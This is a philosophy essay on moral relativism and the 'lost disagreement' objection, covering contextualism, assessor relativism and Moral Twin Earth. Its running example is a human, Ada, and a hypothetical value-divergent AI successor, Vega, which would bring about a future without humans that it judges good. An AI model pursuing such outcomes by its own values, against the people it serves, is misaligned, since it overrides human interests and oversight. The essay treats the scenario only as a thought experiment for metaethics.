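# Can humans and AI successors with different values disagree about what is good? Moral relativism and the problem of lost disagreement

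## Two verdicts on one future

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to some standard, such as the code of a society or the values of one person. Its opponents, moral objectivists, hold that at least some moral judgments are true whoever makes them and whatever that person values. The idea of relativism is old. Herodotus, as retold in Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, contrasted Greeks who burned their fathers' bodies with Callatians who ate theirs, both as a mark of respect. But relativism became a major topic in philosophy only in the twentieth century, after anthropologists such as Franz Boas and Ruth Benedict attacked the assumption that European morals were superior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the American Anthropological Association declared in 1947 that moral values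 are relative to cultures.

Those debates were about human societies, but the same question arises for AI systems that may one day shape the future in place of humans. A value-divergent successor, or "successor" for short, is such a system whose basic values, and not merely its factual beliefs, differ from human ones. Suppose a successor would bring about a future that it calls good and a human calls bad. It seems obvious that they disagree, but one well-known form of relativism makes it hard to say what they disagree about.

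### Ada, Vega and future F

Ada is human and Vega is an AI successor. Both are considering a possible future, F, in which the human line has ended, friendship has almost vanished and discovery goes as well as it could. They give F the same ratings, from 0 to 10, for human survival, friendship and discovery, but they differ in how much each of the three counts.

| | Rating of F | Ada's weight | Vega's weight | Points for Ada | Points for Vega |
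|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendship | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Discovery | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Total out of 100 | | | | **14** | **91** |

Ada and Vega both count a future as good if it scores 50 or more. In this example, a standard is a set of weights plus that pass mark. Ada concludes that F is not good, and Vega concludes that it is.

Real values don't come as three integers, but the numbers ensure that Ada and Vega aren't disagreeing about facts or arithmetic. Both accept that F scores 91 on Vega's weights and 14 on Ada's, and neither has anything left to look up. They have a *fundamental disagreement*, which is an apparent moral disagreement that would remain if both sides knew all the facts and reasoned without error. The word "apparent" leaves open whether the disagreement is real, since that is the question at issue. "All the facts"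 has to exclude the disputed verdict. Otherwise an objectivist could say that full knowledge includes knowing whether F is good, and such cases would be impossible by definition.

Most moral disputes involve more than a difference in values. People who argue about the death penalty often have different beliefs about its effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists self-interest, prejudice, a lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection as further ways to explain a dispute away. If Vega liked F only because Vega flourishes in it, an objectivist could easily attribute Vega's verdict to self-interest, but the example excludes this by stipulation.

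Whether humans have any fundamental disagreements among themselves is an open empirical question. One candidate comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who traced higher rates of certain kinds of violence among white Southerners in the United States to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They linked that culture to settlers whose forebears were herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle thieves. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this difference in attitudes could well survive full information. Critics reply that no one has checked whether it would survive careful reflection. The puzzle about Ada and Vega requires only that two minds *could* differ in their weights with no error on either side, which seems easier to grant for a human and a machine than for two Americans.

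### What "good" is used to say

James Dreier, a philosopher who has defended a relativist account of moral language, starts from words like "I" in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (2009). His example is the sentence "I live in Colorado". Any English speaker knows what it means, and that meaning is the same whoever utters it. But what a person *says* with it depends on who is talking. When Alistair utters it, he is claiming that Alistair lives in Colorado, whereas Dreier would be claiming that Dreier does. "Here" works the same way with places.

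So "meaning" can refer to two things. One is a fixed rule that a speaker has to grasp to use the word at all. For "I", the rule is that it picks out whoever is speaking. The other is the result of applying the rule on a particular occasion. Dreier, borrowing terms from the philosopher David Kaplan, calls the rule the word's *character* and the result its *content*. A character is a function that takes a context of speech and returns a content.

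Speaker relativism is the view that "good" said by a speaker means, or is true according to, that speaker's own standard. In its usual form, contextualism, "good" behaves much as "I" does. The fixed rule is something like "meets the standard of whoever is speaking". Apply the rule to the two verdicts:

- When Vega utters "F is good", Vega says that F scores 50 or more on the weights 0, 1 and 9. F scores 91, so this is true.
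- When Ada utters "F is not good", she says that F does not score 50 or more on the weights 5, 4 and 1. F scores 14, so this is true as well.

(Assessor relativism, a rival view, has Ada and Vega deny and assert one and the same claim, whose truth depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it.)

Neither of these facts is peculiarly moral. Dreier compares "It rained yesterday", which states an ordinary fact about the weather on a certain date; only the wording depends on when the speaker is talking. Ada can accept the fact Vega stated, but she cannot state it in Vega's words, just as Dreier cannot report Alistair's address by saying "I live in Colorado".

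For a contextualist, a speaker's attitudes settle which property a moral word picks out, but they are not part of what the speaker says. Suikkanen distinguishes this from an older theory on which "F is good" means "I approve of F", so that Ada and Vega would be talking about themselves. In Suikkanen's example, a utilitarian, Peter, and a virtue ethicist, Julia, both say that eating meat is wrong. On the contextualist view, Peter has said that it fails to maximise happiness, Julia has said that a fully virtuous person would not do it, and neither has mentioned an attitude.

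The autobiographical theory and contextualism can give different answers when people imagine changing their minds. Suppose someone had persuaded Ada to adopt Vega's weights. Would F then have been good? On the autobiographical theory it would, since she would have approved of it. A contextualist can say it would not, because Ada is asking the question now, and her current weights of 5, 4 and 1 fix what she means by "good". On those weights F scores 14 in every scenario, including the one in which she has come to like it.

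Relativists disagree about whether a speaker's standard is the one she actually has or the one she would have after more thought and better information. In this example, neither Ada's weights nor Vega's would change with more thought and better information.

### Neighbouring views

Several other doctrines go by the name of relativism or sit close to it, and they give different results for Ada and Vega.

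The plainest claim is that values differ. Philosophers call a strong version of this descriptive moral relativism, the view that moral disagreements between societies are in fact deep and widespread. Such disagreement has no direct bearing on which moral views are true. An objectivist can agree that Vega's values are nothing like Ada's and still hold that Vega is wrong.

Relativism about the *agent's* standard is a claim about which demands apply to whom. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Gilbert Harman, perhaps the best-known modern defender of moral relativism, describes a case he used to give students. Invulnerable Martians land on Earth. They do not care about humans at all and have no reason not to harm them. Harman asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to do so. Some students said no, and others came to agree once he pressed them on whether an act can be wrong for someone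 who has no reason to avoid it.

If those students are right, an act should be judged by the standard of whoever performs it, so Ada would have to judge Vega's conduct by Vega's weights. When Vega brings F about, both would have to say that Vega does nothing wrong, and there would be no conflict between their verdicts to explain. Under speaker relativism, by contrast, Ada can condemn what Vega does, because she judges it by her own weights. In any case, "F is good" is a verdict on an outcome rather than an act, so there is no agent whose standard could replace the speaker's.

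In an earlier paper, *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) argued that a person can consistently accept relativism about agents while rejecting relativism about the meaning of moral judgments, or the other way round. An existentialist might hold that each person is subject only to principles he or she accepts, and still deny that two conflicting judgments about that person could both be correct. Harman was inclined to accept both kinds, which may be one reason readers treat them as one.

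Some philosophers think there are no moral truths. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are always false. Others hold that such judgments are neither true nor false, except in the trivial sense in which calling a remark true is a way of repeating it. A speaker relativist, by contrast, holds that Ada and Vega both speak the truth. David Velleman, another relativist, stresses in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that someone who denies that any morality is universal must also say that local moralities are real moralities, or else they are a nihilist.

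### Why anyone believes it

Dreier's main reason is that speaker relativism explains why moral judgment seems to have a built-in connection to motivation. If Ada called F a terrible outcome but didn't care at all whether it happened, others would start to doubt that she meant it. *Internalism* is the thesis that this connection is part of what moral judgment is. It is puzzling if "good" names one property for everybody, because people can recognise a property without caring about it. Ada knows that F scores 91 on Vega's weights, for example, and doesn't care. Speaker relativism removes the puzzle because it ties "good" to the speaker's own motivating standard, so anyone who sincerely calls F good is attracted to outcomes like F.

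The autobiographical theory handles this less well, as Suikkanen explains, following Dreier. On that theory, a false moral claim is a false report of one's own attitudes, so a person who makes one lacks the motivation the claim describes. Yet people often act on mistaken moral beliefs. Suppose Ada makes an addition error and gets 64 for F. She will falsely say that F is good and start working towards it, and a contextualist can explain both.

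Velleman's essay explains why it matters that the speaker's standard stays unstated. A tourist on Fifth Avenue who asks the way to Washington Square can use the answer "straight ahead". "Washington Square lies straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020" expresses the same fact, but the tourist can use it only if he knows that he is Velleman and that it is noon on that day. In the same way, "F is good" guides Vega when it occurs in Vega's own thinking, whereas "F scores 91 on Vega's weights" is a report that a historian could record.

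Harman regarded relativism as a claim about the world first and about language second. A thing moves only relative to some frame of reference, but people who have never heard of frames still make good judgments about what is moving. Harman thought it made more sense to count these judgments true when people get the relative motion right than to call them all false. He treated judgments of right and wrong the same way. On his view, people who believe in absolute morality are responding to some framework whether they realise it or not, and their ordinary judgments are true if they get that framework right.

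Fundamental disagreement further supports the view. An objectivist who sides with Ada has to say that Vega has missed something, even though Vega knows every other fact that Ada knows and has made no mistake in reasoning. The only sign of this failure is Vega's verdict. Suikkanen reports that many people find it smug to explain disagreements between humans this way, because people usually conclude that their own community is the one that is good at moral inquiry.

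These reasons are not equally strong. The argument from motivation depends on internalism, which even some relativists contest. David Wong, for example, defends a form of relativism but criticises internalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism. Someone who accepts internalism can also explain it without relativism, by holding that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. Harman's analogy is incomplete too, because physicists had independent grounds for giving up absolute motion, while he and the objectivist disagree about whether there are comparable grounds for giving up absolute goodness. Still, the reasons show that speaker relativism is a serious theory, with advantages to weigh against its drawbacks.

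### Disagreeing without talking

The best-known problem with moral relativism concerns disagreement, a word with two senses. In a passage quoted in *Having a disagreement* (Pietroiusti 2022), the philosopher John MacFarlane distinguishes *being in* disagreement, which is a state, from *having* a disagreement, which is something people do together. The ancient Greeks and Indians were in disagreement about what to do with the bodies of the dead before any traveller had told either people about the other. Conversely, two people who agree about everything at issue can have a long disagreement because each has misunderstood the other.

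Pietroiusti himself is interested in the activity of disagreeing. He imagines two people eating cake. One says it isn't tasty. The other says it's delicious but adds that everyone has their own taste, and the first happily accepts this. They have voiced opposed attitudes, but they are not having a disagreement because, he argues, neither demands that the other come to share their view.

Ada and Vega may never make any demands, since Ada could write down her verdict on F and die centuries before anyone builds Vega. If they are at odds, it is in the way the Greeks and the Indians were. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, gives two everyday examples of disagreement without contact. At ten he called fish sticks delicious; he now thinks they are not, and takes himself to disagree with his younger self. He also describes two research groups, each unaware of the other, who reach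 opposite conclusions about whether an epidemic probably came from birds, and anyone who reads both reports can see that the groups disagree.

Ada and Vega may never have a conversation, so any disagreement between them must lie in their two verdicts or in the states of mind behind them. If speaker relativism is correct, the verdicts look no more opposed than "My name is John" said by one person and "My name is not John" said by another, a comparison MacFarlane himself makes.

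## The objection that relativism loses the disagreement

Philosophers have used the comparison with names to argue that speaker relativism is false. Call two claims *exclusionary* if at least one of them has to be false. Applied to Ada and Vega, the argument runs:

1. In their verdicts on F, Ada and Vega each speak of their own standard.
2. So what they say is compatible.
3. Two parties disagree only if their claims are exclusionary.
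4. Ada and Vega disagree.
5. So premise 1 is false.

Line 2 follows from premise 1 because F can score 14 on Ada's weights and 91 on Vega's, as in fact it does. If disagreement requires exclusionary claims, then Ada and Vega do not disagree, and yet they seem to. So premises 1, 3 and 4 cannot all be true. The objector gives up premise 1, but other choices are possible:

| Position | Rejects | Reason |
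|---|---|---|
| Moral realism (the main form of objectivism) | 1 | "Good" names the same property whoever says it |
| Assessor relativism | 1 | Ada denies the very claim that Vega asserts |
| Attitude theories | 3 | Two parties can disagree by having conflicting attitudes |
| Accepting the loss | 4 | Ada and Vega only seem to disagree |

Expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes instead of stating facts, reject premises 1 and 3. Some contextualists try to revise premise 1 so that the two verdicts conflict.

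### From Moore to "lost disagreement"

G. E. Moore gave an early version of this objection in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy*, a lecture included in *Philosophical Studies* (1922). He was arguing against Edward Westermarck, who held that to judge an action wrong is to judge that actions of its kind tend to make one feel moral indignation. If so, Moore replied, "wrong" stands for something different depending on who says it, just as "I" does. When one person calls an action wrong and another denies it, they differ no more than two people who say "I came from Cambridge to-day" and "I did not come from Cambridge to-day". On this view, anyone who thought they differed would be making a mistake so gross that Moore could hardly believe people make it.

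Moore also considered the view that "wrong" reports the feelings of an impartial spectator in the speaker's society. On this view, two members of one society could have a real difference of opinion, but people from different societies never could, and he found this almost as hard to accept. He made the same points about judgments that one state of things is better than another, and those judgments are closer to the dispute about F.

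He had a related complaint about ranking moralities. Westermarck believed that some moral beliefs are more refined than others, but on his theory "A's morality is higher than B's" could only mean that A's morality is the speaker's own. Ada faces the same difficulty. If she calls her values better than Vega's, under speaker relativism she seems to be saying only that hers do better by her own standard.

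Moore did not think any of these arguments was absolutely conclusive. He was attacking the theory that moral judgments describe the speaker's feelings, which contextualists reject. But his objection requires only that a moral word refer to different things for different speakers, so it applies to weights of 5, 4 and 1 as much as to feelings of indignation.

MacFarlane aimed the objection at contextualism and extended it to words such as "delicious", "funny" and "likely". He drew the comparison with names while arguing against contextualism, and he called the difficulty the problem of lost disagreement.

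Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, describes the problem for content-relativism, the view that different speakers use the same moral sentences to say different things. For example, when Immanuel says that one ought to tell the truth even to axe-wielding maniacs, he means that acting on a universalizable maxim requires it. If Jeremy said the same sentence, he would mean that truth-telling maximizes happiness. Finlay writes that content-relativist views *seem* unable to accommodate *some* of the cases that people intuitively recognise as disagreements. Relativists can therefore try to explain the appearance, but even one case they could not explain would be a problem. Finlay is a content-relativist himself, and he reports that philosophers have widely considered the objection fatal. When he informally polled the audience at a metaethics workshop in 2016, he estimated that fewer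 than 5 percent of those who responded had any sympathy for his view.

### What supports the premises

Finlay mentions two other attractions of premise 1. It offers a way to say what things in the world moral claims could be about, and it fits the way most linguists now treat words like "ought".

Other words whose content varies with the speaker support premise 3, that disagreement requires exclusionary claims. Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, points out that when one person says "I am tired" and another says "I am not tired", they do not even appear to disagree. Two people may argue about whether Jim is tall, but the argument ends when they discover that one meant tall for a twelve-year-old and the other meant tall for a grown man. It seems that people whose claims are compatible either do not disagree or have merely misunderstood each other.

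But experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe count against the premise, and Björkholm does not rely on it. She challenges contextualists to explain how the two speakers can share a topic. This weaker challenge is still a problem for speaker relativism, because Vega's verdict appears to be about one set of weights and Ada's about another.

Much of the evidence for premise 4, that Ada and Vega disagree, comes from how people reply to each other. MacFarlane observes that if someone calls apples delicious, it is natural to answer "Wrong!" or "That's false". Neither answer would be appropriate if she had said that apples taste good to her. In Finlay's example, when one person says that Elmer ought to receive the inheritance, another can reply "No, he ought not to" or, according to many philosophers, "That's false". But when two people are choosing a restaurant and one says "I like Mexican",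 the reply "That's false, I like Thai" makes no sense. Finlay finds "No, I like Thai" acceptable, though others disagree. If he is right, "No" can mark a mere clash of preferences and is weak evidence of a contradiction. "That's false" is better evidence, but Finlay notes that many experimental subjects hesitate to use such words when a moral dispute is clearly fundamental.

People also retract moral claims. In an example from Brogaard's *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* (2008), John once said that a form of female genital cutting was wrong and now thinks it is not. When reminded of his earlier statement, he says "I was mistaken", rather than that he was right by the standards he had then. By contrast, someone who has called Michael Jordan tall among men in general but not tall among NBA players will explain that both remarks were correct.

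Reports of other people's beliefs raise a further problem. Ada can say "Vega believes that F is good". But if "good" refers to Ada's own standard when she uses it, her sentence means that Vega believes F scores 50 or more on Ada's weights. Vega doesn't believe this, because Vega knows that the score is 14.

In *Contextualism, Moral Disagreement, and Proposition Clouds*, Suikkanen discusses another test, which he takes from Gunnar Björnsson and Finlay. If speaker relativism is correct, Ada should be able to say, "Vega says something true when calling F good, but F is not good," which sounds like nonsense to most people.

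These tests show that people treat moral words very differently from "I" and "tall". They are weaker evidence about whether people are right to do so. The tests also concern conversations between humans, who usually share many values, so when one party is a successor, they support premise 4 only if the results extend to that case.

### Accepting the loss

There is a good case for denying that Ada and Vega disagree, though the denial may sound desperate. If they each wrote down everything they believe about F without using "good" or any similar word, their lists would match line for line, including F's scores on both sets of weights. An objectivist will say that the lists omit one further fact, whether F is good. But the objectivist must then explain what that fact is, and the mere impression that Ada and Vega disagree does not explain it.

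Finlay, defending a different view, suggests a simple explanation for that impression. Ordinary speakers have no theory of what moral words mean, and specialists cannot agree on one. In real disputes it is often hard to tell whether two people have different standards or different beliefs about what a shared standard requires. Because people often do contest a single claim, they naturally assume they are doing so in the unusual case where only their standards differ. This also answers Moore's point about gross mistakes. Speakers can miss a difference in standards because the standard behind "good" goes unmentioned, whereas every speaker knows that "I" refers to whoever is talking.

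Harman's comparison with motion suggests that people can discover that they don't disagree and lose nothing of value. A passenger on a train says that her suitcase is not moving, and someone on the platform says that it is. If neither has heard of frames of reference, each may think the other is wrong, although both are speaking truly. Similarly, if Ada accepted that Vega's verdict was compatible with hers, she would not have to resign herself to F. She could still dread F, warn others about it and try to stop Vega from bringing it about.

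The precedent also exposes a weakness. The argument about the suitcase ends once both people understand frames of reference, and the one about Jim ends once both say what they mean by "tall". But Björkholm stresses that moral disputes persist after each side has made its standard clear. Ada and Vega have known both scores from the beginning, so ignorance of each other's weights cannot explain why they seem opposed.

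Someone who accepts that the disagreement is lost can reply that the two sides still have conflicting aims, though not conflicting beliefs. This is plausible, but attitude theorists think nearly the same thing and call that conflict a disagreement, so the two positions may differ only over what counts as one. Another problem is that accepting the loss implies a widespread error among people who argue about morality. Speaker relativism was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that implication.

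### One standard per conversation

A contextualist who wants to keep the disagreement can change whose standard counts. The philosopher Keith DeRose faced a parallel problem about knowledge. A sceptic tells someone "You don't know", and the other person answers "Yes, I do". If each uses "know" by their own standard of evidence, both may be right. In a passage that MacFarlane quotes, DeRose declines to conclude that both speak truly and don't contradict each other. He borrows David Lewis's image of a scoreboard that records the state of a conversation and changes with what the speakers say. If they share one scoreboard, with one standard on it, the sceptic denies exactly what the other person affirms.

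For "good", the scoreboard would hold one set of weights and a pass mark. While Ada and Vega were talking, "F is good" would mean that F passes on those shared weights. DeRose prefers the view that neither side speaks truly when the two push the score in different directions. Alternatively, the shared weights could be the average of Ada's and Vega's, which is 2.5 for human continuation, 2.5 for friendship and 5 for discovery. F would then score 52.5 and narrowly count as good. Ada's verdict would be false merely because Vega had joined the conversation, although Ada had made no mistake about F or about what she values.

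MacFarlane is fairly sympathetic to the single scoreboard as an account of what happens within a conversation. He suggests that speakers who see they have no common standard may keep making claims in order to establish one. But he objects that people also disagree across conversations. He disagrees with his ten-year-old self about fish sticks but is not in a conversation with him. If he overhears some ten-year-olds calling knock-knock jokes funny, he may think they are wrong, though they may not know he is there. And if someone brings together the two groups that studied the epidemic, they will accept that their conclusions disagreed rather than protest that both could be right. Each case involves two conversations and so two scoreboards, which makes the claims compatible again.

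MacFarlane argues that a shared scoreboard makes sense only if conversations have boundaries, which makes it hard to count Ada and Vega as parties to one very long conversation. Suppose Ada writes "F is not good" and dies, and Vega reads and answers her note three centuries later. If Vega's answer creates a single conversation with averaged weights, it makes Ada's statement false, though it was true when she wrote it, and the next reader may make it true again. If it does not, each verdict has its own scoreboard and the disagreement is lost as before.

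Replacing the standard of a conversation with that of a community doesn't help either. As Björkholm notes, this accounts for disagreement only among members of the same community. Moore made the same point about societies. A human and an AI successor built centuries after her death may well belong to different communities.

Björkholm proposes that the speakers share a question. When a conservative and a progressive discuss whether abortion is wrong, they both accept "Is abortion wrong?" as the question to settle, without agreeing on which property "wrong" refers to. Several claims count as "yes" answers and several as "no" answers, depending on the moral norm. The conservative asserts a "yes" and the progressive a "no". Both claims may be true, but neither speaker accepts that the other's claim settles the question. This proposal gives up premise 3 but still explains why the two are not talking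 past each other.

But Ada and Vega never take up a question together. Björkholm suggests that accounts like hers could either cover only disagreements in conversation or count people who never meet as disagreeing if they *would* disagree in conversation. The second option covers Ada and Vega, but it seems to get the explanation backwards. If they met, they would argue because their verdicts were already opposed.

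### Restoring the conflict in what is said

Other contextualists try to show that the claims themselves conflict. Loveall (2018), in *Metaethical Contextualism and the Problem of Disagreement*, does this for speakers who are moral realists. Loveall argues that when such a person calls abortion wrong by the standard of divine command, part of her claim is that this standard is objectively true. A utilitarian who denies that abortion is always wrong says the same of utilitarianism, so they cannot both be right. But if no standard is objectively true, as many relativists think, then both are mistaken. This account restores the conflict but gives up the relativist's original result that both sides speak truly.

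Suikkanen points out that people belong to many moral communities at once. He describes a young woman in France who escaped from a family that was about to force her to undergo a clitoridectomy. When such a person says "What they are doing to me is wrong", the relevant moral code could be French society's or the Algerian immigrant community's, since she belongs to both. Suikkanen concludes that someone who makes a moral claim puts forward a "cloud" of propositions, one for each community they could reasonably have in mind.

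Suppose Ann says that eating meat is not wrong. Her cloud of propositions includes one about her personal code, another about her country's code, and so on. Ben replies that it is wrong, and he can reject any of these propositions. Suikkanen thinks that moral talk serves to coordinate action, so Ben should choose the propositions whose rejection will put real pressure on Ann. These are about close-knit communities that she identifies with and whose values she shares. Ben then rejects something Ann has asserted, which is an ordinary disagreement. An eavesdropper could reject it too, so the account also covers disagreement with people outside the conversation.

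This leaves cases in which the two sides share no values or communities. Suikkanen imagines a vegan and a carnivore of this kind and suggests that they can still contest a proposition about the code of most of mankind. But Vega is not part of mankind, and the code of most humans may put no pressure on Vega. Even if it did, the proposal would fail because every proposition in Ada's cloud concerns how F fares by the standard of some person or community. Ada and Vega both know all such facts, so Vega cannot honestly reject any of these propositions that Ada can honestly assert. Clouds can explain a disagreement in which someone is mistaken about what a standard requires, but a fundamental disagreement involves no such mistake.

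Brogaard's view, which she calls perspectivalism and MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism, avoids this difficulty because it gives "good" the same content for everyone. Vega asserts that F is good, and Ada denies that same claim. The standard that determines whether the claim is true varies, and for each assertion it is normally the speaker's own. When Ada says that Vega's claim is false, Ada is the speaker, so her weights apply and she is right. Similarly, John's current standard applies when he says that he used to be mistaken about genital cutting. Brogaard considers her view less radical than assessor relativism, and prefers it for that reason, since each assertion is true or false no matter who assesses it.

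MacFarlane had already argued that views of this type allow only a "faux disagreement". Suppose that "It is night" expresses a claim that can be true at midnight and false at eight in the morning. If one person asserts it at midnight and another denies it at eight, the second can truly say that the claim the first asserted is false. Yet they do not disagree, since each was right about the time when they spoke. On Brogaard's view, Ada and Vega are in the same position. Vega's assertion and Ada's denial are each accurate by the speaker's own weights, so both can still be right about the claim they now share. MacFarlane instead judges both verdicts by one standard, that of whoever is assessing them.

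## Moral Twin Earth

Moral realists hold that "good" names the same property no matter who uses the word. They therefore have to explain how the word comes to name that property for both a human and a successor, given that Ada and Vega apply it so differently. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that one prominent group of realists cannot explain this and so ends up with relativism. Their best-known argument is Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment from the early 1990s.

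### Water on Twin Earth

Moral Twin Earth adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s imagined a planet almost exactly like Earth. The clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its people drink and call "water", is not H2O but a compound with a very different microstructure, which Putnam labelled XYZ. The two liquids look and taste the same.

Putnam argued that "water" refers to H2O when an Earthling says it and to XYZ when a Twin Earthling does. McPherson's *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* illustrates this with an Earthling who says "My glass is full of water" and a Twin who replies "Your glass is not full of water". The Earthling has said that the glass contains H2O, and the Twin has denied that it contains XYZ. Both are right, and they have nothing to argue about once they learn that their words refer to different substances.

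The two speakers can be near duplicates who both habitually call clear, drinkable liquids "water", but their communities have been drinking and talking about different substances. In Putnam's explanation, someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" presupposes that it is the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. Whether it is the same liquid depends on its chemical makeup, even if she knows no chemistry.

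### Boyd's theory of moral words

Putnam's account appealed to naturalist moral realists, who hold that moral facts are objective and belong to the natural world that science investigates, because it suggested a way to answer Moore. Moore had argued that "good" does not mean "pleasant", since anyone who understands the question "Is pleasure pleasant?" knows that the answer is yes, but people can understand "Is pleasure good?" and still wonder about the answer. He thought the same test would rule out any other definition of "good" in natural terms. But water is H2O, though no one could learn that from the meaning of "water", so perhaps goodness is also some natural property that the meaning of "good" does not reveal.

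Richard Boyd developed this idea in 1988. On his theory, roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say using the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include fairly reliable ways of recognising instances, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. The property then *causally regulates* the use of the word. For example, people handle H2O, test it and correct each other, so what they say using the word "water" gradually becomes more accurate about H2O. Boyd thought that some natural property regulates the use of "good" in the same way. David Brink, another naturalist, suggested that things are good to the extent that they help satisfy human needs, wants and capacities.

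The theory allows for a lot of moral disagreement among humans. According to Boyd, Newtonian physicists were referring to mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Similarly, two people with opposite moral opinions can refer to the same property if that property regulates the language they share.

### Two planets, two properties

Horgan and Timmons asked what would happen if the regulating property varied. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions. They normally act on these judgments and treat them as especially important in deciding what to do. But a different property regulates their use of these words. On Earth, let's suppose, it is a consequentialist property, such as maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is a deontological one, such as conforming to a principle that everyone could will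 as a universal law.

Suppose that killing one innocent person would save many others. An Earthling calls the killing good and a Twin says it is not good. If Boyd is right, they are in the same position as the two people with the glass. The Earthling has truly said that the killing maximises happiness, and the Twin has truly said that it fails the universal-law test. But Horgan and Timmons think it far more natural to say that the two differ in their moral beliefs than in what they mean by "good". Experimenters have since tested this intuition.

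From this intuition they infer that the two words have the same meaning. With its assumptions made explicit, as McPherson does, the argument runs:

1. The Earthling and the Twin disagree about more than words.
2. Two people who use "good" in this way disagree about more than words only if they express the same concept by it.
3. So "good" expresses the same concept on both planets.
4. If a concept is not relative to the speaker, it refers to the same property wherever people use it.
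5. So, if "good" is not relative to the speaker, it refers to the same property on both planets.

Boyd's theory implies that "good" refers to two different properties, so the theory must be false.

The condition about relativity matters because a speaker relativist, who thinks "good" works like "I", can accept that Ada and Vega share a concept. But sharing a concept in that sense isn't enough for them to disagree, so the intuition that they do disagree counts against speaker relativism as well as against Boyd.

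R. M. Hare had made a similar argument decades earlier. *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics* (Klenk, 2021) recounts his story of a missionary among cannibals. Both sides use "good" as a general term of praise, but the missionary applies it to gentle people and the cannibals to people who collect scalps. Hare argued that if "good" simply described what each side praises, they would not be disagreeing, which he found absurd. Horgan and Timmons used the same idea against a modern theory of reference that was supposed to avoid the defects of older definitions.

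### Vega as a Twin Earth speaker

Ada and Vega fit the pattern if "good" guides Vega's choices as it guides Ada's. Vega pursues what it calls good, recommends it to other successors and criticises those who get in the way. If Vega used the word only to grade machine parts, we would hardly be tempted to see a dispute. But different properties regulate the two uses. What people call good in Ada's community has come to follow the property of passing on Ada's weights, while among successors it has come to follow that of passing on Vega's. On Boyd's theory, then, Vega truly says that F has one property and Ada truly denies that F has another.

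Speaker relativists reach the same result from the speaker's own standard, whereas Boyd reaches it from the causal history of a community's language. The two theories differ if one of Ada's neighbours adopts Vega's weights and calls F good. A speaker relativist has to say that the neighbour speaks truly, but Boyd can say that the neighbour is mistaken, because the human property still regulates the language the neighbour is speaking. Boyd's theory is therefore objectivist about disputes among humans, but it gives the same answer as relativism when a human argues with a successor.

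That is the "one easy step" in Horgan and Timmons's title. They call a relativist account of a word *chauvinistic* if it ties its meaning so closely to how one group happens to use it that genuine disagreements disappear. A realist who accepts such an account can hardly object that speaker relativism loses the disagreement between Ada and Vega.

Horgan and Timmons believe their recipe works against nearly every naturalist form of moral realism. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, for example, hold that the content of a moral word comes from a network of connections that people find compelling, including clear cases of wrongdoing and links between moral judgment and motivation. On their view, the word refers to whatever best fits the network. But a slightly different network on Moral Twin Earth could fit a different property best, and then the two planets' moral words would again refer to different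 things and the disagreement would be lost.

The argument does not refute every form of realism. Moore, for example, was a realist who thought that goodness was not a natural property. But McPherson notes that Moore had little to say about how people's use of a word connects it to such a property, so Moore did not explain why Ada and Vega would refer to the same one. *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (Dunaway and McPherson 2016) proposes that some properties are easier to refer to than others, so communities that use a word somewhat differently can still refer to the same property. Ada and Vega would then contradict each other if one of these easier properties were close enough to both their uses of "good".

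McPherson also describes a general diagnosis that an opponent of realism could offer. When two communities use a word for the same purposes in deliberation and criticism, that is enough to make people think the communities disagree, but it may not be enough to make the word refer to the same property in both.

### Would the two communities converge?

In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2002) defends the realist by arguing that Horgan and Timmons have not described their case fully enough. Realists like Boyd and Brink care about where moral inquiry is heading, not just what people believe now. If Earthlings and Twins reason equally well and start with many of the same beliefs, it is unclear why they would end up with different theories. Merli suspects that few moral theories are stable under scrutiny. Views that mix consequentialist and deontological elements, for instance, may prove untenable,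 so people who start with quite different beliefs could reach the same theory. The same property could then regulate the use of "good" on both planets.

Suppose the Earthlings and the Twins end up with different moral theories after all. The Earthlings think they have decisive objections to deontology, the Twins think they have decisive answers, and neither side can persuade the other. Merli thinks one might then begin to doubt whether they are talking about the same subject. He adds that the case seems like a real dispute partly because consequentialism and deontology each capture something in people's present, unrefined moral thinking.

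In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen defends Boyd with a related dilemma. For Boyd, "good" refers to goodness only if people's use of the word puts them in a position to learn more about goodness. If the two communities would converge as they learned more, they were probably referring to the same property from the start. If they would not converge, and neither luck nor bias is to blame, at least one of them must differ in some important way. It may have begun with too many false beliefs about goodness, its methods for learning about goodness may be unreliable, or "good" may play a different role there. In each case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that the two communities use "good" to refer to the same thing.

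How much this helps depends on what would make people converge. *moral twin earth* (2011), a blog post, poses a dilemma for the realist. If ideal reasoners need only be consistent, informed and reflective, they could settle on any of several coherent moral views. If they must also be sensitive to the *right* considerations, they may well converge, but then the realist needs some basis for saying which considerations are right. McPherson raises a similar problem about the "end of enquiry". People might stop disagreeing because of effective propaganda, so the phrase has to mean the end of *ideal* enquiry. But Earthlings and Twins would presumably disagree about what counts as ideal too, and one could construct another Twin Earth case about the word "ideal".

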